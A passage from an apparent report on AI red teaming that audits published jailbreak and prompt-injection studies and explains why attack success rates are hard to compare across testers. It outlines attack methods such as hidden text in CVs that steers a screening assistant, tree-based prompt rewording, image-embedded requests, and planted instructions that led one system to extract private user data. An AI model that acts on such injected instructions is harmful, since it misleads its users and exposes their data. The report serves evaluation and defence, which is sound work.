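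| Inputs | 40 CV files exactly as uploaded |
| Attempts | Five per CV, each in a fresh session, 200 in all |
| Judge | Version 1.3 of a script that looks for "interview" in the recommendation field; a person reread every success and 30 failures |
| Baseline | The same CVs without the hidden text, five times each: no recommendations in 200 |
| First result | Three recommendations in 200: two for CV 17, one for CV 31 |
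| Confirmation | CV 17: 21 of 50 with the hidden text, none of 50 without it. CV 31: 1 of 50 with the hidden text |
| Impact | Observed: wrong recommendations. Possible: interviews for unqualified candidates, if nobody checks |
| Evidence | All 550 transcripts and tool logs, failures included |

The confirmation runs do the most to help an outsider reproduce the finding. The first result is a success rate of 1.5%, so someone who repeated 20 of the 200 attempts at random would probably not see the failure. But CV 17 works 42% of the time, so six attempts with that file give a 96% chance of seeing it. CV 31 works about 2% of the time, perhaps less, and would need about 149 attempts for a similar chance.

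The tester repeated the baseline for CV 17 because five clean runs of that file would have been compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, about the same as the rate with the hidden text.

RockCyber considers a result that nobody can reproduce an anecdote rather than a finding, which is too strict for rare but serious failures. If an assistant sends out a list of applicants once in 10,000 runs, few outsiders will see it happen, but a complete log would still prove that it did. Reproduction is better suited to testing claims that an attack works *often*.

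### Four published findings, layer by layer

The six layers from the beginning (technique, code, prompts, judge, target and transcripts) can also serve as a scorecard for real publications. These four come from different kinds of tester:

- In June 2025, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, used garak to compare three models trained to reason step by step with three similar models that lacked this training. Two of the researchers were at the University of Waterloo and the third at NVIDIA.
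- In May 2026, Dheekonda and colleagues let Dreadnode's AI agent attack Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta.
- In November 2026, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, described how six models responded to Scale AI's 1,849 prompts for cyber misuse.
- In September 2026, OpenAI claimed in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that internal and external testing had shown the model to be much more resistant to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A system card is a developer's own report on a model's tests and risks.

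In the table, the Scale column covers what accompanies the headline figures, and the OpenAI column covers the system card's summary of jailbreak testing.

| Layer | Krishna and colleagues | Dheekonda and colleagues | Oathout and colleagues | OpenAI on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique description | Open | Open | Partly open: types of request and tactic | Partly open: kinds of test |
| Code | Open, but garak version missing | Partly open: free toolkit, agent needs Dreadnode's platform | Not given | Closed: internal attack software |
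| Attack prompts | Partly open: in garak, not in the paper | Partly open: goals public, most prompts not | Number and type only | Not given |
| Judge | Partly open: garak's detectors, not named individually | Partly open: model named | Partly open: rule in one sentence | Not given |
| Target's version and settings | Partly open: public weights, no sampling settings | Partly open: model and host named | Partly open: month and type of model | Partly open: model named |
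| Raw transcripts | None | Selected examples | Not given | Not given |

#### The garak study

Anyone with the necessary hardware can rerun the study by Krishna and colleagues. garak is free and the models' weights are public, so an outsider can test the same, unchanged models. The paper leaves out the exact prompts to avoid providing a guide to jailbreaking, but anyone can read garak's prepared prompts in its code. The paper also omits the garak version, which is more serious because a newer version might send different prompts.

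An outsider can also audit part of the study from its published tables. Across 35 probes, attacks succeeded on average 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% of the time against the others. But 17 of the 35 probes are variants of a single role-play jailbreak. If the study's seven attack categories are weighted equally, the order reverses, to about 45% for the reasoning models and 44% for the others. The conclusion that reasoning models are slightly more robust therefore depends on how many variants of each attack the researchers ran.

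Weighting the categories by their number of probes gives about 44% and 47%, close but not equal to the published averages. Explaining the difference would require the logs.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) uses a language model to try several rewordings of a request, drop the weak ones and develop the rest. It succeeded 81.5% of the time against the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 but only 3.7% of the time against DeepSeek-V3. All six published TAP rates are multiples of 1/27, which suggests nine prompts with three replies each. If so, TAP succeeded 22 times out of 27 against R1 and once against V3. Luck is very unlikely to explain that gap, but nine prompts are a narrow basis for general claims about TAP.

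Krishna and colleagues sampled each prompt three times "to account for generation variability". Three replies are too few to do this for any single prompt, since a prompt that works 5% of the time has only a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries.

The researchers counted a reply as a success only if it complied fully, but they published no replies that would let readers check those verdicts. An auditor who obtained garak's report files could check a sample of verdicts fairly quickly.

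#### The Llama Scout case study

Dheekonda and colleagues published more of their setup. They name the target, the company that hosted it (Groq), the attacker model, the judge, three attack methods and five prompt settings, one of which leaves the prompt unchanged. They took 68 goals from a public set of 80. An outsider with access to Dreadnode's platform could run much the same assessment, and someone without access could build something similar from the free toolkit. Either way, the attacker model would write new prompts, so the rerun would test the techniques and not the original attacks.

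The headline result is an attack success rate of about 85%, but the published totals cast doubt on it. The agent carried out 674 attacks and the platform recorded 573 findings, which gives the 85%. But the platform also sorted the outcomes into 401 jailbreaks, 20 cases of partial compliance and 253 refusals, so only 421 attacks succeeded even partly. If each attack produced at most one finding, the other 152 findings must have been refusals, which matches the number of findings that the platform rated as low in severity.

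The 85% appears to include 152 refusals. The attacks produced a jailbreak 59.5% of the time, which is still a poor result for Llama Scout but much less dramatic than 85%.

The separate success rates for the three attack methods are also puzzling, because 100%, 100% and 96% can't average to 85%. Perhaps Dheekonda and colleagues counted a goal as achieved if any version of the attack worked, but they don't explain this.

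A deeper audit would need the stored conversations and should use a different judge to score them, because Kimi K2 served as both attacker and judge. Attacks of this kind keep rewording a prompt until the judge gives it a high score, so they tend to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses. The paper acknowledges that automated judges can overestimate severity. Until someone checks the conversations independently, readers have to rely on Kimi K2's scores for the 401 jailbreaks. Dreadnode also sells the platform, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high success rate in three hours without any code.

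#### Scale's cyber-misuse results

In Scale's September 2026 test, a language model counted a reply as a violation if it was offensive in orientation and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%. Scale reported these figures without naming the models.

An outsider can't rerun this test from such a description, but can use Scale's grading method. A grader first rates the request without looking at the reply, because a request seems more malicious after a dangerous reply than after a harmless one. The grader then rates how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to supply. For example, a working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical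 one if the user named a target.

An outsider could apply these rules to new prompts and models of their choice to test the general claim that open-weight models answer much of what closed models refuse. The results wouldn't confirm or refute the 44% figure, which came from Scale's own prompts and a simpler yes-or-no rule.

An auditor with access to Scale's files could check the lowest rates. One per cent of 1,849 is about 18, so each of the two best models had at most 18 violations, which an expert could reread in an afternoon. The judge's errors matter a great deal at rates this low. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200, about nine of the violations would be false. Searching the remaining replies for violations that the judge missed would take longer. Without the files, readers have to rely on Scale, which sells this kind of testing, for the choice of prompts and the verdicts.

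#### OpenAI's external testing of Astra

OpenAI's claim that Astra is more robust gives an outsider the least information to check. In the summary, the company says it bases this claim on offline tests and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing. It also rechecked jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new automated attacks with its latest internal attackers. This part of the summary gives no success rates or numbers of attempts. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI says Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests drawn from real use and human red teaming.

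People with access to Astra can attack it with their own methods. If OpenAI still offers GPT-5.6 Sol, outsiders can attack both models and see whether the claimed improvement shows up. But this would be a new test, and as mentioned above, Astra may respond differently to accounts that OpenAI has flagged. Auditing the original claim would require records from OpenAI and its external testers. For now, the public has to trust OpenAI about how much more robust Astra is and how hard the testers tried.

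Outside testers sometimes publish their own results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the firm's 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores measure how well the models can attack computer systems, not how reliably they refuse to, so they don't support the claim about jailbreaks. They do make that claim more important, because a jailbreak of a more capable model can do more damage.

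### How often developers publish reproducible evaluations

The Transparency Index gives a broader picture. It scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, and Wan and colleagues count an evaluation as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts. Of the 13 companies, this many met the standard:

| Subject of the evaluation | Companies that publish results | Companies that make them reproducible |
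|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Risks, before release | 4 | 1 (IBM) |
| Effectiveness of safety measures | 3 | 0 |

A claim that a model has become harder to jailbreak belongs in the last row. RockCyber cites a 2023 audit that also found no company with reproducible evaluations of its safety measures, so there is little sign of progress between the two findings.

Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the difference between the first two rows. Good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could expose the company to lawsuits. IBM's score of 95 out of 100 shows that a company can disclose far more than its competitors do. But IBM mainly serves businesses, which may value disclosure more than consumers do, so its example doesn't show that the leading laboratories could disclose as much without harming their business.

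Releasing a model's weights doesn't make its evaluations reproducible. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of their models in the Index, but none of them published the code and prompts behind their evaluations. Outsiders can at least run their own tests on these models without worrying about unannounced updates.

The Index's standard covers only two of the six layers. A company could meet it with an unreliable judge and no published transcripts, or miss it despite publishing every transcript because it hadn't released its code. The results also describe flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so they don't cover Astra. This third edition still seems to be the newest. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an October article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, treats it as current.

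The fall in the average score from 58 to about 41 is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than that article's headline suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some companies did disclose less than before, but we can't tell from the average how much of the fall is due to them.

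Only five of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) disclosed which outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. An outsider auditing such an evaluation for any of the other eight wouldn't know which tester to ask for records.

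## When can two testers' attack success rates be compared?

A company that runs a free scanner on its customer chatbot and then hires a red team ends up with two attack success rates. If the scanner's rate is 4% and the red team's is 56%, the red team may have used better attacks, but it may also have made more attempts, counted them differently or used a judge that classifies more replies as harmful.

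In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, explain when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. They liken a success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial, which doctors use to predict what will happen to future patients. A red team's rate is likewise an estimate of how often a certain kind of attack would succeed against the system.

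A meaningful comparison is possible if two conditions hold:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the two rates estimate comparable quantities. If a trial compared three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one, the new treatment could look better just because its patients had less time to die. Enrolling more patients wouldn't help.
- **Measurement validity:** each rate accurately measures the quantity it is supposed to estimate. A trial that recorded some dead patients as alive would fail this condition.

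### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model with three parts to specify what an attack success rate estimates. The success criterion determines which replies count as system failures, such as any reply that reveals another customer's order. The goal distribution describes which harmful requests matter and how common each one is. The conditions cover what attackers know, what access they have, and which methods and resources they may use.

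The goal distribution, the success criterion and a rule for combining several attempts at the same goal define the true probability that an attack succeeds. Testers can't observe this probability directly, so they use a list of prompts in place of the goal distribution and a judge in place of the success criterion. Either substitute can be poor.

### The best of 392 replies against a single reply

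In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their new jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with GCG, the token-search attack described earlier. They reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG against Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and concluded that their method was more effective.

But the two methods used different numbers of attempts. For each goal, Generation Exploitation collected eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 replies, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG collected a single reply per goal. A prompt that works only 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98.

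Generation Exploitation might still be the better method, but these two rates can't show it. GCG produces 500 candidate strings for each goal as it runs, so a fairer test would have tried 392 of them and counted a goal as achieved if any worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiment to see how much repetition contributes. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under each of the 49 settings. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose at higher temperatures, which make the model's choice of words more random.

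This can happen because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more prompts. If two prompts in ten always work and the others never do, the success rate is 20% for both a single reply and the best of 49. If all ten prompts work 20% of the time, the single-reply rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. Repetition doesn't explain the whole effect, though, because the single-reply rate also rose noticeably with temperature on the smaller 7B model.

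The researchers then sent 160 unmodified prompts to the 7B Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a very high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, the judge counted at least one reply as a success. Chu and colleagues, who compiled these prompts, had earlier tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model with about 50 attempts per goal. The best method reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, and Llama 2 is an old model. Still, a tester who reports a best-of-50 rate should show that the attacks do better than sending the unmodified prompt 50 times.

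Testers can also differ on whether one attack has to work for every goal. Suppose a tester has ten attack templates and 100 goals, and each template works on a different ten goals. The best template has a success rate of 10%, but if a goal counts as achieved when any template works on it, the rate is 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies use the same term, "Top-1", for both rates. Some testers also score an attack on the prompts they used to develop it, which makes it look stronger than it would on new prompts.

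Testing with conversations instead of single prompts can change which system looks safer. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with single prompts and 11.16% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in conversations, 7.89%, but a higher rate than that with single prompts, so it looks safer than Claude only in the conversation test.

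A model's settings also affect its attack success rate. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning mode in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its attack success rate in conversations by almost 45 points. Cisco ran fewer than 100 conversations per model on average, so small differences may be due to chance, but this one is probably too large for that.

### Prompts that break no rule

A test prompt is valid only if a system that complies with it has failed. Each of the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues was supposed to break one of 16 rules drawn from AI companies' usage policies. Yet models complied with many of them without any attack, at rates of 0.31 to 0.52 depending on the model, and 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, including adult content. One prompt in that category asks how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that no reasonable reading of the providers'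 policies forbids explaining this.

They also compared the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one prompt would clearly violate the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts ask whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign emails for different groups of voters, so a model can answer "yes" without writing an email. In the sample replies that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the prompt that clearly called for a violation.

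Another reader might classify some of the borderline prompts differently, since the policy also forbids "facilitating" political campaigning. But Chu and colleagues took a success rate above 0.80 in this category as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were vulnerable despite OpenAI's ban. That conclusion is weak if most of the prompts don't clearly ask for anything banned.

Invalid prompts can even reverse the safety ranking of two systems. Suppose 30 of 100 test prompts are harmless. A chatbot that answers these 30 and refuses the 70 harmful ones gets an attack success rate of 30%. A chatbot that refuses all the harmless prompts but answers ten harmful ones gets 10% and looks safer.

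Comparing rates across different kinds of harm has a similar problem. A vendor's report might show a chatbot failing more often on hate speech than on crime, but the hate-speech prompts may have been harder to refuse. The comparison is more meaningful if the prompts are a sample of what real users ask, because the rates then measure how often each kind of failure occurs in real use.

### How a judge can make equal systems look different

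Even with valid prompts, a judge's mistakes can distort a comparison. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the tester counts one reply per goal, the expected success rate is:

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems (α = 0.5), and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The table shows how the results can still differ, using 100 successful and 100 failed attacks per system.

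| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge counts | 76 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Failed attacks that the judge counts as successes | 16 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correct verdicts | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Reported success rate | 92 of 200 (46%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

A buyer would conclude that System A is safer, although only the judge's mistakes differ. Correcting for those mistakes requires both of the judge's error rates rather than its overall accuracy. Rearranging the formula gives α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which is 0.5 for both systems.

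Under the formula, a system that never fails also gets a success rate equal to the judge's false positive rate. The error is much larger when a tester counts a success if any of many replies is flagged as harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time. With 392 replies per goal, it would report a success for 98% of the goals even if the system refused every time. With 50 replies, a 3% false positive rate would produce a success rate of 78%, so judge errors might explain part of the 83% that unmodified prompts reached.

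*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that Best-of-N, an attack that sends huge numbers of slightly altered requests, had the highest success rate in one comparison of attacks but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. The paper's broader claim, that judges do little better than a coin flip, needs more caution. People labelled only replies that a first judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample was unusually difficult. The paper also gives 1,437 harmful replies out of 6,642 as 78%, when the correct figure is 22%.

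Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, had four automatic judges score the same 596 replies, which three people had already labelled. One judge was the classifier that HarmBench's developers trained for this task, and the others were general language models. Gao reports each judge's recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful). The success rates in the last column follow from these figures.

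| Judge | Recall | Precision | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.835 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.810 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.940 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.889 | 3% |

Better judges would probably disagree less. The three language models are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage, because its developers had collected these replies to validate it.

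Gao's experiments also suggest why a judge's errors may depend on the target. When Gao added one sentence of refusal before harmful replies, the language models acting as judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. A chatbot that apologises before complying could therefore look safer than one that just complies.

Real comparisons show similar effects. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues that used a rule-based judge and a ChatGPT judge. Both often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

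Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes the false positives but doesn't add the successes that the judge missed. Precision also depends on the true success rate. For System B in the example above, the judge's precision is 75% when half of all attacks succeed, but only 25% when a tenth do. So a tester can't measure precision on a model that is easy to attack and apply it to one that resists most attacks.

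*Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which presents a red-teaming framework, treats success rate as "comparable across models". Running the same attacks through the same software removes many differences, but the judge may still make different mistakes on different models. The framework keeps every prompt, reply and verdict, so a user could check for this by labelling a sample of replies from each model by hand.

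### A scanner's score and a vendor's score

Two testers can report different attack success rates for the same weakness if they count successes differently. Suppose every attack on the company's chatbot works on 4% of tries. A scanner that counts each reply separately will report 4%. A red-team vendor that makes 20 independent tries per goal, and counts the goal as achieved if any of them works, will report 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%.

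If the scanner is garak, the company can use hit@k to get a figure closer to the vendor's. But garak can't estimate hit@20 for a prompt with fewer than 20 usable replies. If the scan collected only five replies per prompt, for example, the company would have to run it again and collect more.

The company also has to know which of the scanner's detectors produced the figure. A public record in AVID (2026), the AI Vulnerability Database, gives garak's results for an Essential AI model on one probe. A detector for toxic language flagged 73 of 256 replies (28.5%), while one that searches for listed trigger strings flagged 205 of 256 (80%). Both figures can be right because the detectors check for different things, but at most one is likely to match what the vendor counted.

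Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested how much garak's results depend on the detectors it uses to judge whether an attack succeeded. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models and had both the detectors and a language model judge the replies. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those. In the 22 categories, the researchers estimate that the detectors were right 72% of the time and the language model 89%.

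The researchers used a third model's verdicts as the standard, and one of them agreed with that model on 93% of 200 replies. The accuracy figures are therefore approximate, but the disagreement between the judges doesn't depend on them. Garak's detectors did better in four of the 22 categories, so it would be better to keep some of them. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since having the language model judge a full scan added about $5.

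Before comparing the scanner's rate with the vendor's, the company should get answers to the same questions about both:

| What must match | Questions about each test |
|---|---|
| Target | Which model version, system prompt, filters, tools and reasoning mode? |
| Goals | Which harmful requests, and which rule would the chatbot break by complying? |
| Conditions | What access did the tester have? Single messages or conversations? New goals, or the ones used to develop the attacks? |
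| Counting | How many attempts per goal? A share of replies or of goals? One attack for all goals, or any attack that works? |
| Success criterion | Does partial compliance count? Does the reply have to be usable? |
| Judge | How often does it make each kind of mistake on this chatbot's replies? |

Researchers differ even on whether partial compliance counts as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes, while Krishna and colleagues required full compliance in their garak study. OWASP warns buyers about vendors that won't answer questions like this, and such a vendor's rate can't be compared with any other.

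The testers can use different judges if the company can correct for each judge's errors. Even repeating the same test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the developer may have trained the chatbot on the scanner's public prompts in the meantime. Garak's relative grades don't solve the problem either. According to garak's *Calibration*, a model with a poor pass rate can get an excellent relative score if the models it is compared with also did badly.

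When the testers' counting rules differ, complete transcripts can help the company compare their rates. The company can take the first attempt at each goal that both testers tried, have one judge score all the replies, and check a sample by hand, including replies the judge didn't flag. This works only if the testers kept detailed logs. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing data wasn't detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

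A large gap between two rates can be informative even if the judge is unreliable, provided that everything else matches. Suppose two chatbots get rates of 5% and 60% on the same test, with one attempt per goal. If the judge catches at least 70% of real successes and wrongly flags at most 30% of failed attacks, the first chatbot's true rate is at most about 7% and the second's is at least about 43%, ignoring chance variation. But if the tests differ, even a gap this large may mean little. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* warns that different choices of prompts, attempts and success criteria can shift a rate by 50 points or more.

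Red teaming can also be useful without producing a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comparisons of rates but accept that much red teaming serves as an "existence proof", showing that a certain failure is possible. If a tester gets the chatbot to reveal one customer's address to another and the logs confirm it, the company knows that its access controls have a flaw and can fix it without finding out whether the attack works 4% or 56% of the time.

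## Which approach finds more?

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which an open toolkit and a commercial team attacked the same system with equal time and access. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to one, a test bed built at the National University of Singapore without company funding. It contains ten open-source agent applications, including a banking assistant, a trading agent and an email agent, with 46 attack scenarios. Each scenario specifies the starting state, the rule the agent must not break and what the attacker may do. A program then checks the application's records for a violation, whatever the attacking tool reports. Adapters connect the scenarios to Promptfoo, PyRIT, Dreadnode's software and DeepTeam, another red-teaming framework.

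So far Zhou and colleagues have reported two runs, both with Promptfoo, and one succeeded. They say this doesn't establish how the four tools compare. All four are software, so even a full set of runs would leave out the consultants that many clients pay for. The rest of the evidence is indirect, and much of it is about something other than which approach finds more.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

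Whether a method is open or closed depends on whether outsiders can read and run it. Whether it is automated or human depends on who writes and sends the attacks. And whether it is fixed or adaptive depends on whether the attacks change in response to the target. These can occur in almost any combination:

| Example | Open or closed | Automated or human | Fixed or adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak's prepared prompts | Open | Automated | Fixed |
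| PyRIT with an attacker model | Open | Automated | Adaptive |
| A vendor's stock jailbreak collection | Closed | Automated | Fixed |
| Consultants working by hand | Mostly closed | Human | Adaptive |
| Gray Swan's competitions | Open test kit, mostly closed attacks | Human | Adaptive when live, fixed when replayed |

If consultants working by hand find more than garak does, it could be because their method is private, because they are human, or because they adapt their attacks. To isolate one of these factors, a study has to hold the other two constant, and none of the studies below fully does so.

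### Automated against human

In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on Crucible, a free practice site run by their employer, Dreadnode. Its challenges include getting a language model to reveal a secret in its system prompt. Users can type into a chat window or send requests from a program. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

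The study's main result is based on about 6,600 pairs of one user and one challenge. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of the pairs where they automated at least part of their attack, compared with 47.6% of the pairs where they did everything by hand. Only 347 pairs involved any automation, and in 187 of these the user also worked by hand.

The automated group made 472.5 attempts on average and the manual group 8.0. The paper gives these as averages per session, but the 868 automated sessions would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total for the whole study. If the figures are instead averages per pair, they match the total almost exactly. The manual group would then have solved one challenge for every 17 attempts, and the automated group one for every 680.

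Users were more likely to write a script when a challenge was hard, and a script's attempts take little effort, so the fortyfold difference doesn't show that people are forty times better than scripts. One script got a chatbot to reveal a hidden database table on its 614th try, long after most people would have given up. In another challenge, a person got a secret on the twelfth message by asking for it as the answer to a riddle. Automation looks better if attempts are free, and worse if the target limits or charges for them.

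The way the study labelled sessions adds to the problem. Mulla and colleagues first classed sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They used these labels to train a classifier, which relied most on the number of requests, and then had two language models examine the sessions that were probably automated. Someone who lost interest after three messages therefore counted as a manual failure, so the comparison is partly between users who persisted and users who didn't.

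Users also chose their own method, and those who can write an attack script probably know more about security. The automated group did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the mix of challenges doesn't explain the difference, but some of these comparisons rest on one or two automated users. A randomised experiment would have assigned users of similar skill to a script or the chat window and given both groups the same number of attempts or hours.

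Mulla and colleagues recommend using human creativity to find a promising attack and software to try variations. That is sensible, but their figures don't support it. Users who combined the two solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. Perhaps many of those who combined them turned to a script because they were stuck.

Dreadnode sells automated red teaming, so its business benefits from both the headline and the claim by Dheekonda and colleagues that its agent reduces weeks of work to hours. They timed the agent on one model and didn't give a human team the same job.

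Microsoft's in-house team has much broader experience, but it did not run an experiment either. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* draws on more than 80 operations up to October 2024. As Microsoft released more AI products, the team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built PyRIT. The team reports that PyRIT helped it find serious vulnerabilities faster and cover more risks, but it still considers people crucial.

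In one operation, testers wrote their prompts by hand. They first used a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the system write a script calling those functions, and the script extracted private user data. The attack depended on the testers seeing how several small weaknesses fitted together, so a scanner that tests one prompt at a time would probably have missed it.

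The team also found that simple techniques often worked as well as attacks that use a model's internal parameters, and sometimes better. One image model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the same request appeared as writing in a picture. These are useful observations from people who have seen many systems, but the paper presents only lessons and case studies. No second team tested the same products in another way, so readers can't tell what PyRIT or the human testers added. Microsoft also sells the products the team tested.

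### Fixed against adaptive

Most of the large-scale evidence on attackers who adapt comes from Gray Swan's competitions, where participants type an attack, see the agent's response and try again. Gray Swan also has its own automated attacker, Shade, and the developers that sponsor the competitions sell many of the models under attack, while UK AISI has no products to sell.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first competition for agents, which Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with UK AISI as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800. They targeted 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed in every scenario. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts.

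The second competition, described earlier as having 464 participants, took place in late 2025. According to Dziemian and colleagues, attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other 11 models in between. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

A few participants strongly influenced this result. Gray Swan looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one participant, and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the next four largest groups also each came from a single participant. Who does the testing may therefore matter as much as the choice between a vendor and a free tool.

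*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competitions in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week bug bounty on agents in the form companies deploy. Reflection co-sponsors the bounty and has entered its own model.

None of these competitions had a comparison group limited to a fixed list of prompts. But Gray Swan reran successful attacks against other models, which gives some idea of how well a fixed list works over time.

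#### How public prompts lose their value

Fixed attacks can be very strong when new. After the first competition, Gray Swan selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With ten tries per scenario, the attacks broke most models in nearly every scenario. They also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't in the competition.

The second competition's set of 2,679 attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed less than 1% of the time when testers replayed attacks from the competitions. The attacks and counting rules differ, so these figures don't form a single trend, but newer models clearly resist old attacks much better.

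Developers can bring this about by training a model to refuse known attacks or by putting a filter in front of it that recognises them. Both methods may also stop similarly worded attacks, in which case some of the improvement is real, but neither necessarily removes the underlying weakness.

Suppose 30 of 100 public prompts work against the CV assistant, and its developer adds a filter that blocks those 30. A scanner that uses the same 100 prompts now reports a success rate of zero, just as it would if the developer had properly fixed the problem. But if a tester rewords the 30 blocked prompts and 25 work again, the assistant is only slightly safer than before.

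Even if a developer isn't trying to cheat, its model may have learned to refuse public prompts before anyone runs the scanner, because those prompts spread through training data, research datasets and other companies' filters. Gray Swan gives developers the attacks on their own models, so a later model's low score on those attacks partly reflects the developer's work to defend against them.

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA, which maintains garak, also warn in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that developers may over-optimise for static benchmarks and get a false sense of security. They trained a small model to write new attacks, using the goals of garak's tests but not its prompts. It succeeded more often than the same model without this training, even on goals left out of the training. The targets were small open-weight models, so the result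 may not carry over to the strongest models. Still, a published goal can remain useful after its original prompts stop working.

Old prompts can still show whether an update has reintroduced a fixed vulnerability, and they may work on models whose developers have done less to protect them. But how well an attack transfers depends partly on which model it was developed against. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Opus. Testing a strong model with prompts developed on weak ones may therefore reveal almost nothing about it.

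#### What a tester gains by adapting

A refusal often reveals what blocked the attack, and an adaptive tester can use this. In the successful GreyZone run, for example, the target was a workplace assistant that could contact a second, private agent holding a confidential merger memo. Promptfoo posed as an ordinary employee without access to the memo and had up to five messages to extract its contents.

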